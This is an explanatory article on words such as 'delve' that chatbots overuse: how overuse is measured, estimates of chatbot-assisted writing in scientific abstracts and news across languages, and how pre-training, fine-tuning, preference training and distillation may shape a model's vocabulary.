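# Characteristic Chatbot Words such as "Delve" and What They Show about a Model's Origin

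## What are characteristic chatbot words, and how does a model acquire its vocabulary?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, use certain words and phrases far more often than people do. The best known is "delve", a slightly bookish verb that was uncommon in scientific writing until 2023, when it began to spread through the abstracts of papers in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's biomedical database. Many readers now take such words as a sign that a machine wrote a text. Some also cite them as evidence that one company trained its chatbot on another's answers, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

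Public discussion of "delve" dates from the spring of 2024. On 30 March Jeremy Nguyen posted a count on X. The word had appeared four times as often in medical and scientific publications in 2023 as in 2022, according to The Decoder's *Statistics on an empty phrase show possible impact of ChatGPT on science*. Patrick Koppenburg posted about the word on 1 April, and Philip Shapira wrote a piece called "Delving into 'delve'". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, cite all three among the people who pointed out the rise, which also included "intricate" and "nuanced". OpenAI acknowledged the overuse of certain words in a post on 8 April. By July the linguists' blog Language Log was discussing an estimate by Kobak, González Márquez and colleagues (2024) in a post titled *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* Their paper, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through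 excess vocabulary*, estimated that "delves" appeared in 25 times as many 2024 papers as the earlier trend predicted.

Nguyen's count did not settle what caused the increase. The Decoder reported that the use of "delve" had already been rising before 2023, and raised the possibility that spell checkers that suggest synonyms might have contributed.

### What makes a word characteristic

A characteristic word is a word or phrase that a chatbot uses much more often than people do when writing the same kind of text. The measure is the word's rate in chatbot text divided by its rate in human text, with both rates in occurrences per million words. "Delves" occurs 183.17 times per million in the abstracts that Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write and 0.32 times per million in PubMed abstracts, a ratio of about 570. "The" occurs roughly 63,000 times per million in the ChatGPT abstracts and 52,000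 in the PubMed ones, a ratio of 1.2. With counts that large, a statistical test would find even this difference significant, but "the" is not characteristic of ChatGPT, so the size of the ratio matters as well as the test.

Comparisons of small rates also require caution. "Surpasses" appears 4.03 times per million words in the ChatGPT abstracts and 1.04 times in PubMed, a ratio of nearly four. But the ChatGPT sample contained only 9,953 abstracts of about 200 words at most, so its rate is based on fewer than ten occurrences.

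The phrase "the same kind of text" matters in the definition because comparing different kinds of text can reverse the result. To get a fair comparison, Juzek and Ward took 10,000 abstracts from 2020, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each in a couple of sentences, and then had it write a new abstract from the summary. ChatGPT's abstracts contain "boasts" 5.37 times per million, about 34 times the PubMed rate, but a collection made up mostly of news and transcripts contains it 14.11 times per million, so ChatGPT would seem to underuse the word if compared with that collection.

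The list of words also depends on the model. Given the same summaries, the later GPT-4o-mini wrote "delves" only 23 times per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 per million to more than 1,000.

A word can also surge in human writing without being characteristic of any chatbot. "Omicron" became much more common between 2020 and 2024 because of a virus variant. "Mash" rose tenfold for no obvious reason, and Juzek and Ward excluded it because ChatGPT is not known to overuse it. Other words are only suspected of being characteristic. The University of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* names "genuinely" as a word that chatbots seem to overuse, but acknowledges that nobody has studied it rigorously.

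Characteristic words don't have to be rare, either. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* lists "key", "significant" and "essential" as AI-typical vocabulary, along with "tapestry" and "delve". People already use "key" so much that a chatbot can hardly use it 500 times as often.

The same definition covers phrases. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019 in natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with language) and had them write new versions of the papers. The original papers contained "rather than" 110 times per million words. GPT-6-sol's versions contained it 1,980 times per million, 18 times as often. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used it slightly less than the human authors.

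"Rather than" is one of several constructions that reject one thing to assert another, and readers complain most about "not X but Y". The habit also appears in Mandarin. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) found that five commercial models used the equivalent, *bushi X, ershi Y*, between 2.5 and 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human writing, although the models and the human writers were answering different prompts.

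Whether a chatbot overuses a phrasing can also depend on the kind of text. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) studied three sizes of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In speeches, the models used the "not X but Y" family of constructions 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 in human speeches, most of which were at least a century old. In informal answers to questions, the models used it less often than people did, at 1.3 times per 10,000 words compared with 8.2. A single figure for Claude's overuse would hide both differences, though Boggia tested seven genres at once and concedes that neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

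Constructions are also harder to count than words. A computer can find "delves" by matching letters, but a search for "X, not Y" also picks up many sentences that just have a comma before "not". When Zamaraeva and colleagues had a model check samples of the matches, 38% of those from 2019 papers were real instances, compared with 94% of those from 2026. The raw counts therefore overstate how often the older papers used the construction and understate its growth.

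### How a chatbot comes by its words

A developer builds a chatbot in steps, and a word can gain or lose ground along the way.

Next-word training comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer gathers web pages, books, papers and forum posts, and at each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one) as the next word. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that followed. That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If one in 5,000 abstracts beginning "This paper" continues with "delves", a well-fitted model will write "delves" after that opening about once in 5,000 tries.

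This step produces a base model, which continues any text it receives and does not yet behave like an assistant. Its word frequencies depend on which texts the developer collected and in what proportions. They also depend on the prompt, because an opening that looks like a scientific abstract makes words common in abstracts more probable. Juzek and Ward list this sensitivity to genre as a separate possible cause of overuse, since ChatGPT may associate science with "delve" and "intricate" more strongly than scientists do.

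Post-training is all the training after this first step, and it turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, the version that people chat with. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts, using the same next-word method as before. People write some of these examples, and other models write many of them. The examples contain far less text than the first step used, but they shape the style of nearly every later reply, so a word that appears often in them could spread well beyond the topics they cover.

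The developer then gathers preference data, which are records showing which of two answers to a prompt a judge preferred. The judge may be a rater (a person paid to compare or score answers) or another model. Among the public collections that Zamaraeva and colleagues examined, GPT-4 judged the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, while people judged the 7,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Collecting the judgments does not change the chatbot, but the records may already contain a preference for certain words. If answers containing "delve" win 52 times in 100, the data contain a slight preference for "delve", even if no rater noticed the word.

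The developer uses these records to train a reward model, which takes an answer and returns a score *r*. In the usual formulation, the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and if A scores one point higher, it wins about 73 times in 100. The reward model has to generalize from a limited set of judgments to answers that no judge saw, and it can end up rewarding surface features that happened to be common in winning answers. Researchers have found reward models that favour length, lists, bold text and emojis, and a word or phrasing could be another such feature.

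In reinforcement learning, the chatbot repeatedly writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Training by imitation moves a word's frequency towards its frequency in the examples. Reinforcement learning isn't tied to human usage in this way, so if answers containing a word score higher, the word's frequency can exceed anything in the data. Developers commonly limit this by adding a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

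Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a variant that skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) groups it with the reward-model method as "learning from human feedback". Many developers also run reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. The score in this training is based on correctness, so any effect on style is a by-product.

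Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, tracked the word "serendipity" through the training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with a published version for each stage. Parikh asked each version to "Pick a word" about 200 times. The base model never answered "serendipity". The word made up 14% of answers after supervised fine-tuning, 7% after DPO, and 2% after reinforcement learning. Part of the initial increase may have come from the model learning to answer such a request at all, and two smaller models never produced the word in 50 tries at any stage. Still, the word's frequency in the 32B model changed at every step of post-training, first rising and then falling.

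Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for ChatGPT because, as Juzek and Ward point out, they do not know what text it was trained on, how it was fine-tuned or who its raters were. Juzek and Ward also note that word frequencies may shift after training because of settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most probable next word.

### Teachers and students

An existing chatbot is a cheap source of example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. In its simplest form, the developer sends the teacher many prompts and uses the replies as fine-tuning examples. These examples include the teacher's writing style along with the content of its answers. If the replies contain "delve" 180 times per million words, so does the student's training material, unless someone filters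 the word out.

A company can distill one of its own models into another. According to Parikh, the Chinese developer DeepSeek made v3-0324, a version of its chat model, by distilling the outputs of another of its models, which reasons at length before it answers. Distillation can also happen between companies, and then a shared verbal habit becomes interesting as evidence of a model's origin. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which presents collections of model-written English and Czech for comparison with human ones, reports 222 occurrences of "testament to" per million in the English collection. It suggests distilled training data as a plausible explanation, since such phrases could pass from model to model.

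Models can also influence one another in less direct ways. The preference data for Tülu 3, an open model, contain answers from 24 models, and GPT-4o judged them. Web text from after 2022 includes machine-written pages, which become part of the data for next-word training. A chatbot trained on such data has learned from many models and may have no single teacher.

### What "origin" can mean

Discussions of where a chatbot's words come from mix several questions. Text attribution is working out which model wrote a given text. The investigator compares the text, which may be only a paragraph long, with samples from the candidate models. Teacher identification is working out which model's outputs were used to train another model. In this case, the investigator can usually query the trained model thousands of times.

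Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) addresses part of the question of which people or documents shaped a model's choice of words. It appeared after readers flagged a prize-winning short story as machine-written. Ai2's search engine counts how often a phrase occurs in the large text collections that a model may have learned from. A match shows that the phrase existed before the model used it, but it cannot identify the writer of the story.

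The writer of a text, the model that the writer learned from, and the original source of a word can all be different. Suppose that chatbot A's raters liked "delve", that a developer trained chatbot B on A's answers, and that B then wrote an essay full of the word. B is the writer, but it learned the word from A, which used it because of the raters' preferences. The more closely B copies A, the easier it is to mistake A for the writer.

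Any explanation of the vocabulary also has to account for why a model favors particular words over similar ones. The linguist Mark Liberman asked on Language Log why ChatGPT would promote "delve" rather than "probe", "seek" or "sift".

There are several possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The words may simply have been common in the text that the model learned to predict. In *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, which Willison discusses in a post, the journalist Alex Hern suspects that the words come from the dialect of raters in countries such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters, whatever their dialect, may use certain words as a shortcut to judging quality. Reinforcement learning may have turned a slight bias in a reward model's scores into a habit that nobody wanted. A student model may have copied the words from its teacher.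 Some of the rise in human writing and speech may also come from people who have picked up the words themselves. Scientific American reports that the researcher Hiromu Yakura suspected this after noticing, about a year after ChatGPT's release, that he was saying "delve" more often.

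## How large were the surges in words such as "delve", and have they lasted?

In 2024 "delves" appeared in 28 times as many biomedical abstracts as its earlier trend predicted, and hundreds of other words rose with it. "Delve" began to decline in new abstracts in the spring of that year. The wider group of words has kept spreading, but the words with the largest increases have changed.

Jeremy Nguyen's count couldn't separate ChatGPT's effect from a rise that was already under way. That requires an estimate of how often people would have used the word without chatbots. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimates this by adapting a method from research on excess deaths. That research compares deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number expected from earlier years, and the paper measures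 excess vocabulary by making the same comparison for word use.

### How the excess-vocabulary method works

Kobak and colleagues took the 15.1 million English-language abstracts that PubMed holds for 2010 to 2024. For every abstract and every word, they recorded only whether the word appears. A word's frequency *p* in a given year is the share of that year's abstracts that contain it at least once. (Occurrences per million, by contrast, count every repetition.)

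They then projected each word's frequency forward from 2021 and 2022 to get an expected frequency *q* for 2024:

*q* = *p*₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(*p*₂₀₂₂ − *p*₂₀₂₁, 0)

If a word's frequency rose between 2021 and 2022, the formula extends the rise at the same pace for two more years. If it fell, the formula keeps it at its 2022 level, which makes the expected frequency higher and the excess smaller than extending the fall would. The formula leaves out 2023 because chatbots could already have affected word use that year.

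Two measures compare a word's real 2024 frequency, *p*, with its expected frequency, *q*. The excess ratio is *r* = *p*/*q*, and the excess gap is δ = *p* − *q*.

Suppose an invented word, "sprindle", appeared in 0.40% of abstracts in 2021, 0.45% in 2022 and 2.20% in 2024. If the rise of 0.05 percentage points a year had continued, the expected frequency in 2024 would be 0.45 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.55%. The ratio of observed to expected frequency is 2.20/0.55 = 4, and the gap is 2.20 − 0.55 = 1.65 percentage points. Among a million abstracts that year, 22,000 would contain "sprindle" instead of the expected 5,500.

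Ratios were high for some rare words, such as "delves" (28.0), "underscores" (13.8) and "showcasing" (10.7). The first version of the paper, which appeared in mid-2024 and could cover only part of the year, gave about 25 for "delves". The largest gaps were for common words, with 5.2 points for "potential", 4.1 for "findings" and 3.7 for "crucial". A word that is already in a tenth of all abstracts can't grow more than tenfold, so ratios alone would miss most of the change in ordinary vocabulary.

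### Verbs in 2024, nouns during Covid

Some words had exceeded a ratio of 28 before 2024. "Zika" reached 40.4 in 2017, after the outbreak of the virus, and some Covid words passed 1,000. The 2024 surges were new in the kind of word involved and the number of words.

To compare years, Kobak and colleagues ran the same calculation for every year from 2013. They counted a word as excess if its gap was above one percentage point or its ratio passed a threshold, which was about 2 for the rarest words and lower for common ones. The pandemic year with the most excess words, 2021, had 190, and 2024 had 454. These totals count "delve" and "delves" as separate words, but merging such forms still shows a rise, from 180 to 343.

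The researchers also sorted all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 by hand into content words and style words, without seeing which year each came from. Content words, such as "masks", name what a paper is about, while style words, such as "intricate" or "notably", could appear in a paper on any subject. The excess words of the pandemic were almost all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", and 79% of the content words across all years were nouns. In 2024 nearly all the excess words were style words. Of these 379 style words, 66% were verbs and 14% were adjectives.

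An epidemic brings new nouns into scientific papers, but it gives scientists no reason to write "underscores" more often. A jump in hundreds of style verbs in the second year after ChatGPT's release suggests a change in how people produce the text. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish an "underscores" written by a chatbot from one written by a person who had picked up the habit, though they expect the effect of people picking up such habits to be much smaller and slower.

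### From a gap to a number of papers

If people's own habits stayed on trend, the gap also gives a lower bound on how many abstracts a chatbot wrote or edited. In the "sprindle" example, 5,500 abstracts would have contained the word anyway, so the other 16,500 contain it because of a chatbot. Each abstract counts once, however often it repeats the word, so these are 16,500 different abstracts. A chatbot probably wrote or edited many more without adding "sprindle", and the gap doesn't include those.

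Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a set catches more chatbot-processed abstracts than counting a single word, but the set can't be too large. Nearly every abstract would have contained at least one of the 379 style words even without chatbots, so the gap for that set would be small. Kobak and colleagues therefore built two smaller sets with no words in common. The set of 291 style words that each appeared in fewer than 2% of abstracts had a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and the set of ten common words, including "crucial", "additionally" and "within", had a gap of 13.4 points. The average gives the paper's main result, that chatbots processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. At about 1.5 million papers a year, that is at least 200,000 papers. For comparison, a set of four Covid words had a gap of 6.9 points in 2021.

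The bound was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia, about 20% for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for papers on computation from China. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined. Some of this variation must reflect how much people used chatbots, but some may reflect how well they hid it, since native speakers may be quicker to notice and delete phrases such as "delves into the intricate interplay". For this reason, Kobak and colleagues suspect that the true rate of use across biomedicine was closer to the highest bounds, above 30%, than to the average.

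Two of the same researchers have since tried to estimate the true rate. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from an identity. Let *b* be the share of papers that a chatbot touched and *m* the share of those papers that contain a given word. Then, in the notation used above:

*p* = (1 − *b*)*q* + *bm*, which gives *b* = (*p* − *q*)/(*m* − *q*)

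If chatbots put "sprindle" into one in five of the abstracts they touch, *b* is 1.65/(20 − 0.55), or about 8.5%, which is about five times the gap. Nobody knows *m* for real chatbot use, but it can't exceed 1, so *b* is at least (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). This bound is never lower than the gap itself. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in PubMed Central, a collection of open-access biomedical papers, compared with the 33% expected from the trend. The gap is 17 points, so *b* is at least 17/67, or about 25%.

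Holzwarth and colleagues then chose sets of words so large that almost every paper contained at least one of them. Assuming that *m* is then close to 1, they treat the bound as an estimate. They estimate that chatbots helped with 31% of abstracts and 52% of full papers in 2024, rising to 68% and 89% by December 2025. A full paper counts if a chatbot helped with any part of it, so these figures don't measure how much of the text chatbots wrote. For random 255-word passages, the December estimate was 68% in Discussion sections and 32% in Methods sections.

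The higher estimates depend more on the projected trend. In 2022, 83% of full papers already contained at least one word from a fixed set of 251, and in 2025, 95% did. The estimate of chatbot use for 2025 was 68%, because most of the papers that would once have lacked all the words now had at least one. But if the share would have reached 88% by 2025 without chatbots, the same formula would give 58%. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated papers and recovered the true rate to within two percentage points, but the simulation kept human word use as it was before chatbots, so it did not test for errors in the trend. As a rough outside check, more than 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley reported using chatbots for help with writing.

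Other methods give widely varying estimates. For computer science abstracts from early 2024, one group estimated 18% and another 35%, according to Holzwarth and colleagues. Both groups compared the abstracts with text they had generated with a chatbot, and the result depended on the model and the prompt. Gray (2025) reviews this work in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* and puts the figure at more than 10% of everything published in 2024. Gray also describes a comparison of several databases in which forms of "underscore" alone were in excess in about 16% of full papers that year. Several of the words tended to appear repeatedly in the same paper, and they were more common in papers that journals later retracted.

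### The 21 words that passed a stricter filter

The excess-vocabulary method uses only published text, so researchers do not have to guess which chatbot scientists used or what they asked it. However, the method does not check whether a chatbot favours the words it identifies. Juzek and Ward added that check in a three-step filter, which they ran on 26.7 million PubMed abstracts downloaded on 4 May 2024.

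1. They compared each word's occurrences per million in 2020 and 2024 and kept the roughly 7,300 increases that passed a significance test. Starting from the largest percentage increase, they read down the list and struck out year numbers and any word with an obvious cause in science or world events, such as "metaverse". When the two disagreed about a word, they kept it. They stopped at 50 words.
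2. They drew up a separate list of words that ChatGPT-3.5 used significantly more than people did, using the rewritten abstracts described in the previous section.
3. They kept only the words on both lists, which excluded unexplained risers that ChatGPT does not overuse. Of the 50 words, 21 remained.

Four of the 21 are forms of "delve" and three are forms of "underscore". The others are "showcases", "showcasing", "surpasses", "surpassing", "intricate", "intricacies", "boasts", "comprehending", "garnered", "emphasizing", "realm", "groundbreaking", "advancements" and "aligns". The table gives occurrences per million for eight of them, in PubMed and in abstracts that two OpenAI models wrote from the same summaries.

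| Word | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, 2024 | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | 183.17 | 23.01 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 | 60.39 | 1,048.94 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | 163.04 | 316.14 |
| showcasing | 0.59 | 8.79 | 30.19 | 58.14 |
| garnered | 2.44 | 13.13 | 20.80 | 173.21 |
| realm | 2.25 | 10.85 | 10.74 | 54.51 |
| groundbreaking | 0.87 | 3.75 | 38.92 | 17.56 |
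| boasts | 0.11 | 1.15 | 5.37 | 0.61 |

In Juzek and Ward's count, "delves" rose 68-fold, compared with 28-fold in Kobak and colleagues' paper. The figures differ because Juzek and Ward compare 2024 directly with 2020 and make no allowance for a trend, though almost all of their 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. They also count repetitions, and their 2024 data cover only the first four months. No single figure for the surge is correct, because its size depends on the baseline and the counting method.

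Juzek and Ward ranked words by percentage increase and stopped at 50, so they never considered words like "potential" and "crucial", which had some of the largest gaps. The 21 words are good examples of chatbot vocabulary, but only a small and unusually conspicuous part of it.

### Surges in other languages

Nearly all the early counts were of English. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) applied the excess-vocabulary method to 398,296 Korean abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. Korean verbs take many endings, so Lee grouped all the forms of a word before counting. Lee then projected each word's trend from the 2018 to 2022 data.

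Lee also tested the method on years before ChatGPT, when any excess had to be a false alarm. For 2022, the largest gap for any style word was 0.7 points. Gaps in 2023 did not rise above that level of noise. The excess began to grow in the second half of 2024, rose steeply through 2025 and levelled off in mid-2026. By then, the verb *sisahada* ("suggest" or "imply") appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, compared with the 5.3% predicted by the trend, while plain verbs such as *araboda* ("look into") had fallen to about a quarter of their expected level.

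Lee estimated a lower bound on chatbot use by choosing the words using one half of the journals and measuring the gap in the other half, so that a lucky choice of words could not inflate the result. The bound is 7.8% for 2024, 20.6% for 2025 and 33.0% for the first eight months of 2026. The same procedure produced false gaps of up to 2.9 points in the years before ChatGPT, so the 2024 figure is modest but real. The size of the 2026 figure is less certain because some of the words may reflect changes in what Korean scholars study. When Lee kept only the words that three language models all classed as style, 14.7 of the 33 points remained. But the gap did not shrink when Lee matched each 2026 abstract with an older one on a similar subject from the same journal.

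Most of these articles also have an English abstract, and the excess appears there in 2023, about a year before it appears in the Korean text. One plausible reason is that the authors first used chatbots for the language they found harder to write. Translation from English doesn't seem to explain the later Korean rise, since the usual signs of translated Korean became rarer as the chatbot words became more common.

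Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, cut each in half, and had GPT-4.1-mini complete the first half. Comparing these completions with the journalists' own second halves gave a list of words the model overused in each language. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's completions and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including unrelated ones. Nouns meaning "importance" were among them in 20 languages, and adjectives like "innovative" in 18.

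Juzek then checked whether the 20 most overused words in each language had become more common in real news between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. They became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. The average change was +15.1%, with rises of 89% in Romanian and 71% in German, while a comparison set of words that the model did not overuse fell by 4.5%. The change in news is therefore far smaller and less uniform than in scientific abstracts. All 34 changes were statistically significant, but almost any change would be in a sample of billions of words.

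The words became rarer in some languages, including Korean. Juzek attributed this to changes in which news sites the collection covered, but timing may also have contributed. In the journals Lee studied, the Korean rise had barely begun by the end of 2024, when Juzek's data stop.

### The fall of "delve"

Changes in writing show up quickly on arXiv because researchers post papers there before journals publish them. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked words month by month in the abstracts of the 1.29 million papers posted there from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" was most frequent from January to March 2024, then declined from April, along with "intricate", "realm", "pivotal" and "showcasing". "Significant" and "additionally" continued to rise.

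The words became notorious in March and April 2024, when two widely read papers named "intricate", "realm" and other words as signs of ChatGPT, and Nguyen's post did the same for "delve". Geng and Trotta conclude that writers kept using chatbots but began to remove or avoid words that might reveal it. Writers still used "significant" because it is too ordinary to raise suspicion and because the paper that had named it drew less attention.

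Leiter and colleagues had also noticed the decline and attributed it to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline started too early for that, because a new model would have taken time to affect finished papers.

The figures in the table above support Geng and Trotta on most of the words. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, wrote "intricate" and "showcasing" about twice as often as ChatGPT-3.5 did and "realm" five times as often. If scientists had accepted the newer model's wording unchanged, those words should have become more common. The exception is "delves", which GPT-4o-mini used only an eighth as often. Writers' embarrassment can explain why its use started to fall in April, and the change of model may have kept it falling. Juzek and Ward warn that the way they ran the test could have produced some of the differences between the two models.

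A writer can easily avoid a word by deleting it or telling the chatbot not to use it. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to avoid "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing" while revising arXiv abstracts, the words became much less common but did not disappear.

Although the notorious words have become less common, Holzwarth and colleagues found that almost all of the 379 style words from 2024 were still more common in 2025 abstracts than in 2022. Most of the 379 are words few readers would think to avoid.

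### New models, new words

By 2026 the chatbots' vocabulary had changed as well. In July *The Economist* published a comparison of human and chatbot writing, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *How to spot AI writing*. *The Economist* had ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok write their own versions of its articles from summaries, without searching the web. The originals and the chatbot versions totalled 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. To avoid mistaking its house style for human style in general, it also compared the chatbots' text with American journalism and popular novels.

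*The Economist* reports that chatbots no longer use "delve" and that "tapestry" has become rarer. They now overuse long words such as "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences", and the word they overuse most is "and". Of the four chatbots tested, only Claude still used more em dashes than human writers, while ChatGPT used fewer than the human writers or the other chatbots. The article gives no rate for "delve" and covers only one kind of writing, so a chatbot that avoids the word in a piece about trade policy might still use it in a scientific abstract.

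In September, Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies appear in search results and chatbot answers, published a larger comparison. *AI Tells* (Druck et al., 2026) compares 10,000 human articles with 90,000 written by nine models on the same topics. Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has released the articles and results for others to check. The paper counts a word or phrase as a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers do. This threshold is low compared with the ratios for "delves", so the thousands of tells it finds include many that no reader would notice.

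Druck and colleagues followed 11 well-known tells, including "delve", through successive versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On average, the tells weakened by between 21% and 50%, depending on the company. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses the familiar ones 29% less often than people do. But Astra has about 3,700 tells, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models share only 45% of the combined list. For example, Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, which uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. By Graphite's measure of overall word use, Astra is a little further from human writing than Sol was.

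Anthropic's models have moved closer to human writing, but the phrases they overuse have also changed. Graphite extended its study on 1 October to include Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. According to Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains*, the new model has 2,548 tells, compared with 2,666 for Opus 5 and 3,746 for Opus 4. "Is genuinely" was 26 times as common in Opus 5's articles as in Opus 5.5's, but Opus 5.5 uses "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers.

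### Why a word list belongs to a period

A word can drop off the list because a developer trains its model not to use it. The clearest case in these comparisons is a punctuation mark, the em dash. Opus 5 used 2.92 per thousand words, about as many as people do, and Opus 5.5 used 0.015. A 99% fall from one version to the next looks deliberate, although outsiders can't rule out that it was a side effect of some other change in training. A developer would have a motive, since a habit that readers mock is bad for the product. Raters may also have begun to mark down answers that contained the notorious words, which would make those words rarer without anyone at the company deciding to remove them.

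This kind of suppression works on habits that people have noticed. The frequencies of other words also change whenever a developer trains a new version, and these changes may be unintended. For example, the frequencies of "underscores" and "delves" changed in opposite directions between ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

Writers' editing changes the published text but not the model. In the months after April 2024, a list made from arXiv abstracts and one made from a chatbot's raw output would have differed on "intricate", though each would have been accurate for its source.

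An old word list gives misleading results when applied to new text. In the Korean journals, the words for "contribute", "emphasize" and "explore" led the first surge but fell back between 2025 and 2026, with "contribute" dropping from 11.9% of abstracts to 7.8%. Over the same period, a Korean word for "mere" rose to 12.3%, eleven times its expected level. The lower bound on chatbot use also rose, from 20.6% to 33.0%, but anyone counting only the 2024 words would have concluded that Korean scholars were giving up chatbots.

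Lee had models of different ages write Korean abstracts to see where the two waves came from. EXAONE 3.5, which the Korean company LG released in December 2024, produced the words that peaked in real abstracts that year. The newer models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, produced many of the words that rose later. With so few models the pattern is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the idea that a model's vocabulary depends on when it was trained as well as which company trained it.

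## Do the words come from the text a model reads or from its later training?

Most of the overuse seems to come from later training, although base models already lean towards some of the favoured words. The evidence does not yet show which step of that training contributes most.

If a chatbot learned its characteristic words from pre-training text, the large body of writing used to train the base model, those words should be common in that text, and the base model should use them about as often as the chatbot does. If the chatbot learned them in later training, they should be rare in the text, the base model should use them about as often as people do, and their frequency should jump at some stage of the later training.

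A word can also be rare in the training text as a whole but common in one part of it. If "in conclusion" appears only in student essays, and these make up 1% of the text, a base model that imitates the text faithfully would use the phrase about 100 times as often when asked for such an essay as it appears in the text overall. A fair test therefore has to compare the model's writing with training text of the same kind.

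### Searching the likely training text

Since OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training text secret, Juzek and Ward searched collections that probably resemble parts of it. They counted their 21 words in arXiv abstracts going back to 1986, in a collection of mostly news and transcripts from 2005 onwards, and in Wikipedia's articles and discussion pages. The words were generally far more common in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts than in these collections or PubMed, though "boasts", which journalists like, was an exception.

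PubMed abstracts are the same kind of writing, so the habits of scientific prose can't explain the 570-fold gap for "delves".

Juzek and Ward also considered whether the training text contains a lot of one national variety of English in which the words are common. They searched the International Corpus of English, which samples many varieties, and none stood out. But most of the samples contain only about a million words, so the search could easily have missed a large difference. At PubMed's rate, "delves" would appear 0.3 times in such a sample, and a variety that used it ten times as often would produce about three occurrences.

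*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) gives more direct figures, based on 100,000 documents sampled from each of two pre-training collections. "Delve into" appeared about 0.6 times per million words in the Pile, on which the Pythia models were trained, and about 4.2 times in Dolma, which Ai2 assembled for its OLMo models. Both rates are low, but the second is seven times the first, so whether a model overuses the phrase relative to its training text depends heavily on which text the researcher counts.

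These searches are evidence against the simplest version of the pre-training explanation, in which the chatbot uses words as often as they appear in its pre-training text. They cannot show what a base model does when someone asks it for an abstract.

### Llama before and after post-training

Meta publishes its Llama models in both base and chatbot versions. The two versions share an architecture and pre-training, so neither the architecture nor the pre-training alone can explain a difference between them.

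Juzek and Ward first gave both versions of Llama 2 the 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones, and measured how predictable the texts were to each model. They used per-word entropy, which they interpret as surprise. The simplest measure of surprise gives each word a score of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to it. Next-word training lowers this score. With natural logarithms, a word scores 0.69 if its probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. A low average means that the text resembles what the model would have written. The paper's formula also multiplies each logarithm by *p*, which strictly makes it a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word.

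| Abstracts written by | Llama 2 Base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The chat model's scores are lower in both rows, so the useful comparison is within each column. For the base model, the two kinds of abstract were almost equally predictable, with ChatGPT's scoring 0.017 higher. For the chat model, ChatGPT's abstracts were easier to predict, by 0.165. Something in post-training moved Llama towards ChatGPT's way of writing, and Juzek and Ward report similar results for Llama 3.

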